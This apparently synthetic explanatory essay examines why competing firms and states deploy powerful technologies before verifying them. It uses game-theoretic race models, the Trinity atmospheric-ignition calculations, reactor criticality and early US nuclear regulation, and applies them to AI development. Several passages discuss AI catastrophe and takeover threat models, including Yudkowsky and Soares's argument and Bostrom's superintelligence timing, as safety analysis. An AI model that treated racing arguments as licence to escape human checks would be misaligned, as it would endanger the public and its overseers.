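# Why competitors deploy powerful technology before they understand it, and when they can agree to wait

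## The problem of deploying before understanding

A firm or state that develops a powerful technology must choose when to put it into use. Studying it first takes time but may reveal failures that its makers did not foresee. A developer with no rivals loses only time by waiting, but one with rivals may lose the market or a military advantage to somebody who stopped studying sooner. Economists and political scientists have examined this pressure in technologies from nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence (AI). Their central claim is that competition leads developers to spend less time on safety than they would choose if they could act together.

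Competitors can launch a technology early without being reckless, even when each wants more study and knows that the others do too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point to a long-standing literature in which competition leads to greater risk-taking when combined with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. They think researchers know much less about when the effect is strong and when it is weak.

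Deployment here means putting a technology to use where its failure can hurt people other than those testing it. Prior verification means establishing, before deployment, that people understand the technology well enough for it to be acceptably safe. Developers can deploy a technology while believing they are only testing it. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The test was also a deployment in the sense used here, because its failure endangered people who were not running it.

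Specialists in military AI expect errors to be most likely early in a technology's use. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops with AI researchers and nuclear-security experts. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the participants agreed the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's mobile missile launchers or advising leaders on whether to escalate a conflict. They expected mistakes and misunderstandings to be relatively likely during this "break-in period", and the risk to fall as the technology improves. This is the judgement of a few dozen experts, and it can't be checked against experience because there has been no nuclear war involving AI.

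Geist and Lohn suggest that in peacetime a developer can do quite a lot of that early learning before anyone relies on the system. Development can continue past the point at which a state could first field the system, until it is more reliable or its limits are well known. They also argue that study alone will miss things, because no nuclear exchange has ever taken place to provide real data, and a simulated enemy is a full test only if the tester can imagine every attack a real one might try. Prior verification can make the break-in period less dangerous but probably cannot remove all the danger, so the developer still has to decide when to deploy.

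### A developer with no rival

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing AI safety frameworks govern whether a company deploys or withholds a model, but do not model the timing of release. The following hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what that timing depends on.

Suppose that one developer has a technology ready. Success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. If the developer deployed today, the probability of disaster would be p0. With study the probability falls over time t as

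p(t) = p0 · exp(−kt),

where k is the rate of learning. The developer also discounts the future at a rate r, since a success that comes later is worth less to it. Deploying at time t therefore has an expected value today of

V(t) = exp(−rt) · (1 − p(t)).

Now consider waiting slightly longer. Per unit of time, the extra study cuts the probability of disaster by k·p, while the delay costs r·(1 − p), the discount on an expected success. Waiting pays as long as the first quantity is larger. The two are equal when k·p = r·(1 − p), which gives the stopping rule

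p* = r / (r + k).

The developer studies the technology until the probability of disaster falls to p*, then deploys it. If r is 5% a year, k is 50% a year and p0 is 20%, p* is about 9%, and the developer reaches it after about 1.6 years.

Deploying at once has an expected value of 0.80, compared with 0.84 at the best date. Waiting is better than deploying at once only up to a little under four years. Waiting five years brings the risk below 2% but lowers the expected value to 0.77. Waiting forever is worth nothing because the benefit never arrives. The rate r can represent any loss caused by delay, such as lost interest on an investment or the deaths of patients before a treatment reaches them.

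In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines the second kind of cost for AI far beyond human ability. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest calculation, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it if the launch goes well. On those numbers, launching raises life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 more years instead, the threshold would be 33%.

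When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. The invented example gives similar results. With r and p0 as above, the developer never waits longer than about 1.6 years, whatever the rate of learning. A fast learner finishes early, and a developer whose k is 20% a year or less gains too little from study to wait at all. Slow learning is therefore a weaker argument for delay than it sounds, at least for a developer who loses only the prize in a disaster.

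The case for waiting depends heavily on whose interests count. The 2026 calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes only people now alive. More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* had included the vast number of people who might live in the future. The loss from delay came out extremely large, but he concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, because on their view it matters most that the good future happens eventually. In a discussion of the 2026 paper on the online forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he was isolating one element of a complicated question and would not endorse the stance all things considered. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position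 he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

For many settings of his model, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system. He also lists ways a pause can backfire. Pausing too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, or hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends.

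### A rival who may deploy first

Return to the invented example and add a competitor. At any moment the rival may deploy first, with a hazard rate h: the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rival does so, the developer gets nothing. The chance that the prize is still there at time t is exp(−ht), so the expected value becomes

V(t) = exp(−(r + h)t) · (1 − p(t)),

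and the same reasoning as before gives

p* = (r + h) / (r + h + k).

The rival has the same effect on the developer as extra impatience. With h at 50% a year, meaning the rival would take two years on average, the threshold rises from 9% to about 52%. The starting risk of 20% is already below that, so the developer deploys at once, even though it has learned nothing new about the technology and thinks it just as dangerous as before. Acting early for fear that a rival will act first is called preemption.

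Even a distant rival can remove the whole waiting period. In this example, any h of 7.5% a year or more does so, and 7.5% corresponds to a rival who would take more than thirteen years on average.

A fixed hazard rate doesn't account for the rival making the same calculation. Suppose two identical developers each choose between waiting 1.6 years and deploying immediately. If they deploy on the same day, each serves half the market, provided its own technology works. If one deploys earlier, it takes the whole market. Each developer's expected payoffs are as follows.

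| | Rival waits | Rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 0.42 | 0 |
| **Developer deploys at once** | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Each competitor does better by deploying at once, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, it receives 0.80 instead of 0.42, and if the rival deploys, it receives 0.40 instead of 0. So both deploy at once and receive 0.40, although both would prefer the 0.42 they would get by waiting together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. When both deploy at once, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment in early 1950, in which Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in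 succession. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

The game changes if customers avoid a firm that launches while its rival is still testing. Suppose this lowers the payoff of a lone early launch from 0.80 to 0.40. Waiting, which brings 0.42, is now the best reply to a rival who waits, while deploying at once is still the best reply to a rival who does the same. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is each side's best choice if, and only if, it expects the other to show restraint. The glossary entry *Assurance Game*, on the website GameTheory.net, gives Rousseau's version, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag by himself will probably go hungry. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in some of their calculations. When the incentive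 to trade safety for performance is moderate, each state refrains from the riskier versions of a technology only if it expects the other to refrain.

In an assurance game, good reason to trust each other may be enough to stop two developers from rushing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by deploying first even if it trusts its rival completely, so something has to change the payoffs to get both to wait.

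The gap between 0.42 and 0.40 is small because the developers count a disaster only as the loss of their prize. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize. A lone developer who took that harm into account would wait until the risk fell to about 0.9%, which takes more than six years. Ignoring the harm to outsiders therefore cuts the time spent on verification from more than six years to 1.6, and competition cuts it from 1.6 years to nothing. If the developers agreed to wait as long as suits them jointly, they would restore only the 1.6 years. However, outsiders can also gain from a technology, and counting benefits that the developer does not capture would bring the best deployment date forward again.

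The example leaves out a lot, most importantly that a rival's disaster may also harm the developer. This could make racing less attractive, since winning is worthless if everyone is ruined. It could also make preemption more attractive, because, as Stafford and colleagues note, a state may deploy a risky technology first to keep a rival from cutting corners. The published models disagree about the result. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg 2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' earnings, and competition still leads them into danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a catastrophe that harms all players equally has no effect on when they deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) finds that either racing (developing as fast as possible regardless of safety knowledge) or pacing (developing slowly enough for safety knowledge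 to keep up) can be an equilibrium, depending on the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' earnings.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk exactly. In reality, prior verification has to reveal how dangerous a technology is as well as make it safer. Bostrom models this with tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best launch date then depends on the results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Deployment can also happen in stages. Landolt and colleagues study a company that gives the defenders of computer systems a head start by releasing a model to them before attackers can use it.

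### What firms and states stand to lose

So far the developer who comes second has received nothing. Let it keep a share s of the prize instead. The rule becomes

p* = (r + (1 − s)h) / (r + h + k).

With h still at 50% a year, a developer who would keep half the prize if it came second deploys at once. A developer who would keep four fifths has a threshold of about 14% and studies for roughly eight months. The pressure to rush depends as much on how bad it is to come second as on how close the rival is, and firms and states differ in how bad coming second is for them.

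Firms compete for revenue, capital and market share. A firm that launches second loses early customers, but it can often still sell something. In Fudenberg's model, firms that stop advancing still earn from the technology they have already built. A firm that must keep raising money to stay in business has less to fall back on, because investors may leave once a competitor is ahead, so s could be close to zero for such a firm.

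States compete for security and relative power, so one state's gain can be the other's loss. Stafford and colleagues represent this with a parameter they call enmity. In their model, two states choose in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version raises both the chance of winning and the chance of a disaster that harms both states. The winner receives 0, the loser receives −e, and each side receives −1 in a disaster, where e is the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore always less bad than a disaster. Even so, higher enmity raises the risk of disaster whenever it has any effect in the model. They give the example of an American weapons programme, where Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, but Russia might.

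Governments have accepted such trades knowingly. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case communications with him broke down. Stafford and colleagues note that he knew "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war. Eisenhower kept the decision secret, so its purpose was to improve the odds of winning a war rather than to deter an invasion.

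The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other when a government treats its companies' technical position as a matter of security. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, subsidises companies that make semiconductors in the United States and bars them from investing in new factories in China or Russia for the most advanced chips. These companies still compete for customers, but the government now has a strategic interest in whether they succeed.

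## The comparison with the atomic bomb and the nuclear power plant

People who worry about competition in AI often compare AI to the first atomic bomb or to a nuclear power plant. Both comparisons are arguments about why developers deploy technology that is too dangerous, and they are easier to test when their premises are written out.

The bomb comparison goes like this:

1. A project is developing a technology that would give it a decisive advantage over a rival.
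2. There is a small chance that the technology will destroy everybody, including the people who built it.
3. The rival is working on the same technology and may finish first.
4. The project therefore accepts a risk that it would refuse if it had no rival.

In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, made this comparison in a comment on a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that people on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, thought a test might ignite the atmosphere and ran it anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks.

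The plant comparison describes an imaginary power plant, since engineers understand real reactors well:

1. The operators earn more each time they raise the plant's output.
2. Above some level of output, the plant destroys itself and its surroundings.
3. Nobody can calculate that level, because nobody can explain how the plant works inside.
4. Operators who raise the output whenever it pays will therefore probably pass the level sooner or later.

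The danger comes from a rival in the atomic bomb comparison, but in the nuclear power plant comparison it comes from the pursuit of profit combined with ignorance, so an operator with no competitors could still cause the disaster.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of theorists to Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. One of the theorists, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. If each fusion reaction released enough heat to cause more of them, the whole atmosphere could burn. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, in Scientific American, recounts that Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe,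 an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who led the project's work in Chicago, that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. In a 1956 memoir, quoted in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. According to *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, the two men continued because they were worried about a German bomb and saw no option but to press ahead while trying to work out the risk. Working out the risk did not delay the project, because only exploding a bomb could ignite the air and the first explosion was three years away.

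The fullest account of the calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They asked whether a region of hot air could gain more energy from fusion than it lost. They worried most about nitrogen, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than oxygen nuclei. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused fusion, although they expected the true rate to be lower.

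Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the surrounding air. The physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. However, the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

The thin margin would matter only if a bomb heated a great deal of air to such a temperature. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller one the fast particles from each fusion would escape before passing on their energy. By a rough calculation from the report's figures, heating this much air would take over a million times the energy that the first bomb released. In a region that large, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off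 still more energy. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, from Inside Science, quotes the report's finding that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

Bethe gives a simpler reason in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reissued after his death (Bethe 2020). Most of a bomb's weight is inert material such as the firing mechanism, so the surroundings never get as hot as the material that explodes. Nuclear reactions become much less likely as the temperature falls.

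Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended less confidently than they began. They could not rule out a "distant possibility" that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, did some of that work and concluded that no nuclear explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans burn.

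The 1946 report came a year after the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so it can't show by itself what the physicists believed beforehand. Horgan recounts in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Bethe said in 1991 he had been completely certain. Bethe's only worry was that the bomb's initiator might fail, because he had helped to design it. Soon after the war he had been a little more guarded. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play down its dangers.

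According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, Fermi joked on the drive to the test site that it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere, and he put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, was startled by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story has a weak source. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly* based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, she wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. The historian Richard Rhodes repeated the story in 1986, adding that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan says only that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this, and gives the odds as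 one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Nautilus.

It is hard to see what calculation could have produced either figure. The report of 1946 compares energy gained with energy lost and contains no such probability. Bethe, who knew the physics better than Compton, did not remember even a small remaining risk. The number is probably best read as Compton's recollection, reported by a journalist many years later, of how safe he had wanted the test to be.

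Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, calls the idea of bounding the risk so exactly "pure fantasy". Within any one model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists chose the right model. Suppose one in a hundred arguments of this kind contains a serious mistake, and in one in a hundred of those cases the atmosphere would ignite. The risk is then one in ten thousand, more than thirty times Compton's limit, however small the calculated risk is.

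Weapons designers did make such mistakes. The Castle Bravo blast was two and a half times as large as predicted because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the ignition risk before Trinity was "maybe 1 percent". This figure isn't based on a calculation either, and it seems too high. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 at the highest temperatures, but it would not have supplied a million times more energy. The physicists had several reasons to expect no ignition, and most of those reasons would have had to be badly wrong for ignition to occur.

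In 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water, Percy Bridgman, another Nobel laureate, objected that nobody could rule out a process that no one had thought of. He wrote that even the best human mind cannot imagine everything that might happen in entirely new territory, and he found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster very weak.

### The race with Germany

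Germany was the rival Compton and Oppenheimer feared. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and the following year the German army began to support a research programme, the Uranverein ("uranium club"). But by autumn 1942 the German leadership had given up on building a bomb during the war.

Polborn cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, as evidence that fear of a global disaster contributed to this decision. Speer wrote in 1970 that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be stopped, and that Hitler did not like the thought of ruling over a "glowing star". If fear swayed Hitler, a state held back from a technology because it might destroy everyone. However, Speer also gives a more practical reason: the physicists told him they could not produce a bomb for three or four years. That delay alone would have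 been enough to end the project in the middle of a war.

The Americans learned this only in late 1944. An intelligence unit called the Alsos Mission followed the Allied armies across Europe, looking for German nuclear scientists and their papers. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg that November and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to having one. In April 1945 the mission found the main German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch in south-west Germany.

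Work at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team there, left at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to deter a German bomb. Almost no one else left for this reason. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though there seems to be no other record of the remark.

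Germany, the rival in the third premise of the bomb comparison, surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. By the time of the test, the physicists also believed there was almost no chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. The history is therefore weak evidence that competition made the project accept a real chance of global disaster.

The history of the atomic bomb better supports two other claims about racing. First, a developer responds to what it believes about its rivals. The Americans, for example, spent two years racing against a competitor that had already dropped out. Second, a project may have acquired other reasons to continue by the time its rival disappears.

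### The bomb and AI as one decision problem

Polborn treats the dilemma of 1942 and the development of AI as the same game. Each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its own technology. For the bomb, x is the yield, and for AI it is how much a system may do independently. A higher x makes the technology more powerful, but above some threshold it destroys everyone. Players don't know the threshold, only the probability F(x) that a given x exceeds it.

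The highest x that any player chooses decides whether there is a disaster. If there is none, player i wins the contest with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how decisive an advantage in power is. When α is close to zero the contest is almost a lottery, and when it is very large the most powerful technology nearly always wins. The winner receives π, the losers receive 0 and everybody receives −1 in a disaster.

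A player who is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival's technology still determines the risk. It does better by loosening its restrictions to match the rival's. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same x, even if some care much less about winning than others. The levels of x that can last depend only on the player who values winning most.

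For the same reason, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible. Safer equilibria can also exist, much as in an assurance game, and Polborn notes that players who moved one after another would reach the best of these. But if α is high enough, the safer equilibria disappear, no matter how little the players value winning compared with staying alive.

In one of Polborn's examples, the risk of disaster rises in proportion to x. If π is 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good. With two players, his formula then gives a risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium of 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. In both cases each player would rather lose the contest for certain and survive, but neither can get that outcome by holding back alone. A player with no rivals wins whatever it does, so in this model it takes no risk.

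The risk is highest with two competitors. When α is 30, it falls from 42% with two players to 21% with ten, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat nine others than to beat one. This result holds as long as the most eager player values victory less than it fears disaster. It also assumes that this player does not change when others join. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include somebody exceptionally reckless, which would raise the risk.

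The model fits what Compton feared in 1942 better than what happened afterwards, because the project could not reach a yield above the threshold. The model fits AI only if looser restrictions give a developer a large advantage and one developer's failure harms the others as badly as itself, and both conditions remain uncertain.

### Why operators can control a reactor

The comparison with the power plant relies on the fact that very little separates a useful chain reaction from an uncontrollable one. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fission releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by other material, and some split more nuclei. Engineers describe the reaction by its multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows exponentially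 if k is above 1.

The speed of the growth depends on how quickly one generation of neutrons follows another. Over 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost at the instant of fission. In a reactor with a moderator, a material such as graphite or water that slows neutrons down, a prompt generation takes about 100 microseconds. The remaining 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which the fragments of the split nucleus give off about 13 seconds later on average. Denker (2021) gives these times in *Nuclear Reactions* and explains that a typical reactor would be unmanageable without delayed neutrons. He says he is not an expert, but the values are standard.

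The few delayed neutrons slow the whole reaction down enormously. Averaged over both kinds, a generation lasts

0.9935 × 0.0001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s,

which is about 850 times as long as a prompt generation. Suppose that an operator raises k to 1.001. If every neutron were prompt, there would be 10,000 generations a second and the power would grow about 22,000-fold in each second. With the delayed neutrons, the power takes roughly a minute to double, so the operator has time to push a control rod back in. A control rod contains a material such as cadmium that absorbs neutrons and so lowers k.

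This protection lasts only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is prompt critical. At a k of 1.0075, the power would rise more than 10,000-fold in a second if nothing stopped it. An increase in k of well under 1% therefore turns a process that takes minutes into one too fast for anyone to react to.

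A prompt-critical reactor does not explode like an atomic bomb. In a bomb, each generation takes a few nanoseconds, so the reaction releases a vast amount of energy before the material flies apart. In a reactor, the heat bursts or melts the fuel and ends the reaction before it can release nearly as much energy. The damage can still be terrible, as it was at Chernobyl in 1986. Designers can reduce the danger by choosing the proportions of fuel and moderator so that k falls as the reactor gets hotter, which partly corrects the rise in power.

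### Fermi's pile and the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. They compare AI to nuclear reactors in the book's tenth chapter and develop the comparison in an online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*.

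Chicago Pile-1 was the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's team built it in 1942 from about 45,000 graphite blocks, stacked by young men waiting for the draft, and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. It had no containment building. The team built it in a rackets court beneath the stands of a university sports ground because the building Groves had ordered outside the city was late. Conant is said to have turned white when he heard about the plan. Compton didn't ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse.

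On 2 December Fermi told an assistant to pull a control rod out another twelve inches, and said that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, and then he shut the pile down. He had raised k to 1.0006. At that level, the rough average used above gives a doubling time of a little over a minute and a half, close to what the team saw. Without delayed neutrons, the reaction would have grown about 400-fold every second.

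Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding kept Chicago safe. Fermi knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, so he knew how far he could push the reaction and went no further. Inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped much if nobody had understood why the blocks got warm. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that he acted fully responsibly, since an unknown effect like the one that surprised the designers of Castle Bravo could have left a contaminated zone in the middle of Chicago. But they think the war may have justified the gamble, because the experiment could not have destroyed humanity.

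They then imagine people stacking the blocks without anyone who understands the reaction as Fermi did. One character says there is no reason to stop, because scientists can't agree on where the dangerous threshold lies. Another answers that the disagreement is itself a reason to stop, because it shows that nobody understands the process. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers are in this position, and that researchers are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled a chain reaction.

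Yudkowsky had said in a 2023 interview that researchers could test control methods on the AI models they had, but that the systems they most needed to control did not exist yet. Making a weak model behave, he said, "isn't the same problem at all" (*Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*). Fermi's team could learn from smaller piles because it had a theory of how k would change as a pile grew. Without that theory, a small pile that only gets warm looks like good evidence that a large one will only get warm too.

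### How far the comparisons hold for AI

The largest difference between the bomb and AI is that the physicists of the 1940s had a theory to calculate with. They could name the reaction they feared, set an upper limit on how fast it could go and compare that with the energy losses. AI researchers can test what a model does and forecast some of the abilities of a larger one, but they have no comparable way to show that a more capable system cannot cause a disaster. A developer who cites Trinity as a precedent for accepting a tiny risk therefore leaves out the calculations behind that estimate. If anything, the ignition question is an example of checking for danger first, because the physicists identified a possible disaster years ahead, calculated with pessimistic assumptions and had their answer before the test.

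Ignorance does not prove that a danger exists, however. The uranium pile had a threshold, but the second premise of the plant comparison is an assumption that AI has one too, so the comparison will not persuade someone who thinks AI has no dangerous threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the threshold on other grounds, which remain in dispute. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) considers the matter open.

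Somebody who is unsure has more reason to be careful, because a good safety record can mean less than it seems to. Suppose the operators of the imaginary plant can raise its output in fifty steps. They think there is a 50% chance that no step is dangerous, and that otherwise the dangerous level is equally likely to be at any of the fifty. The first step then carries a 1% risk. After forty safe steps, the chance that the plant is harmless has risen from 50% to 83%, so the operators are right to feel more confident. But the risk of the next step has also risen, to about 1.7%, because any dangerous level must be one of the remaining ten. A safe record would be more reassuring if the early steps were the most likely to be dangerous.

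The plant comparison is weakest on scale. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but people elsewhere survive and can learn from it. Each operator also has a good reason for caution, because keeping output low protects its own plant whatever happens at a competitor's plant a thousand miles away. In Polborn's model, a player cannot protect itself by holding back, because any player's disaster kills all of them. The nuclear equivalent would be something like a series of bombs that yield more gold the larger they are, until one of them ignites the air. Every owner would profit from the next size up, and no owner could stay safe by stopping alone. Critics of AI companies who expect a global disaster have something like this in mind, while a company whose worst failure would be local is closer to an ordinary reactor operator.

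Reactors also need licences. In the United States a company must satisfy a federal regulator before it can run one, so a reckless operator can't just start first. No federal law requires a similar licence to train or release an AI model. But a licensing system is only as good as its tests. A nuclear regulator can ask how k will change when the core heats up because physicists know how to work that out. An AI regulator could impose a delay today, but would find it much harder to specify what a developer must show to end it.

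The two comparisons support the conclusion that if a failure would harm everyone, nobody can calculate how close it is, and coming second is a serious disadvantage, then each developer has reason to go further than they would all choose to go together. Under those conditions, a run of earlier successes is also a poor guide to when they should stop. Neither comparison shows how likely an AI disaster is, and the wartime story does not show that people will risk the world to beat an enemy.

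## What happened when reactor makers competed

Civil nuclear power is a test of whether competition leads developers to deploy a technology before they understand it. In the United States, private manufacturers competed to sell reactors, while Soviet state ministries built them without competitors. Both countries ordered large reactors before their engineers knew how the safety systems would behave in an accident.

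### Builders who wanted a limit on liability

Governments were in a hurry to develop commercial reactors before companies were. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote these reactors and to protect the public from them. Officials mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). One AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race" as early as 1953.

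In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reviewed a plan by Detroit Edison and other utilities to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The experts said they lacked the information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin anyway, on condition that the company settled the safety questions before the reactor ran. One commissioner said that waiting for an answer "might delay a very important program". In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

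Power companies were much less eager than the AEC. Reactors cost more than coal plants, and a bad accident could ruin the owner. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but much less than a serious accident might cost. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel into its Indian Point plant, near New York City, until someone solved the insurance problem. A manager at General Electric (GE) told Congress in 1957 that without government cover GE would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

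Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government promised $500 million of coverage on top of the $60 million available privately, and victims could not claim more than the total unless Congress voted extra money. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because it had no reliable way to estimate the damage from an accident.

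A cap on liability weakens a reactor owner's incentive to check for safety problems. A 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Suppose a programme of safety tests costs $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by one in ten thousand. On average, the tests prevent $700,000 of damage a year, seven times their cost. But the owner's private insurance pays only the first $60 million, and the owner isn't liable for the rest, so the owner and its insurer together save only $6,000 a year. Including the loss of a $66 million plant raises the saving to under $13,000, which is still far less than the tests cost.

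The Act was responsible for only part of this gap. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so bankruptcy would have limited its losses even without the Act. Price-Anderson's larger effect was probably to let companies go ahead. While utilities refused to load fuel without insurance, the insurers' doubts held them back much as a requirement to verify the technology first would have. The government removed that obstacle without resolving the doubts. An article in the magazine Regulation (2002) counts the Act among subsidies to nuclear power worth tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

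Anderson also used the bill to improve the checks on reactors. Angered by the Detroit permit, he added clauses that gave the advisory committee a legal basis, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor.

### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

In 1963 GE offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The industry called this a turnkey contract, because the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. GE underbid both Westinghouse, its main rival, and the makers of coal plants. It expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market.

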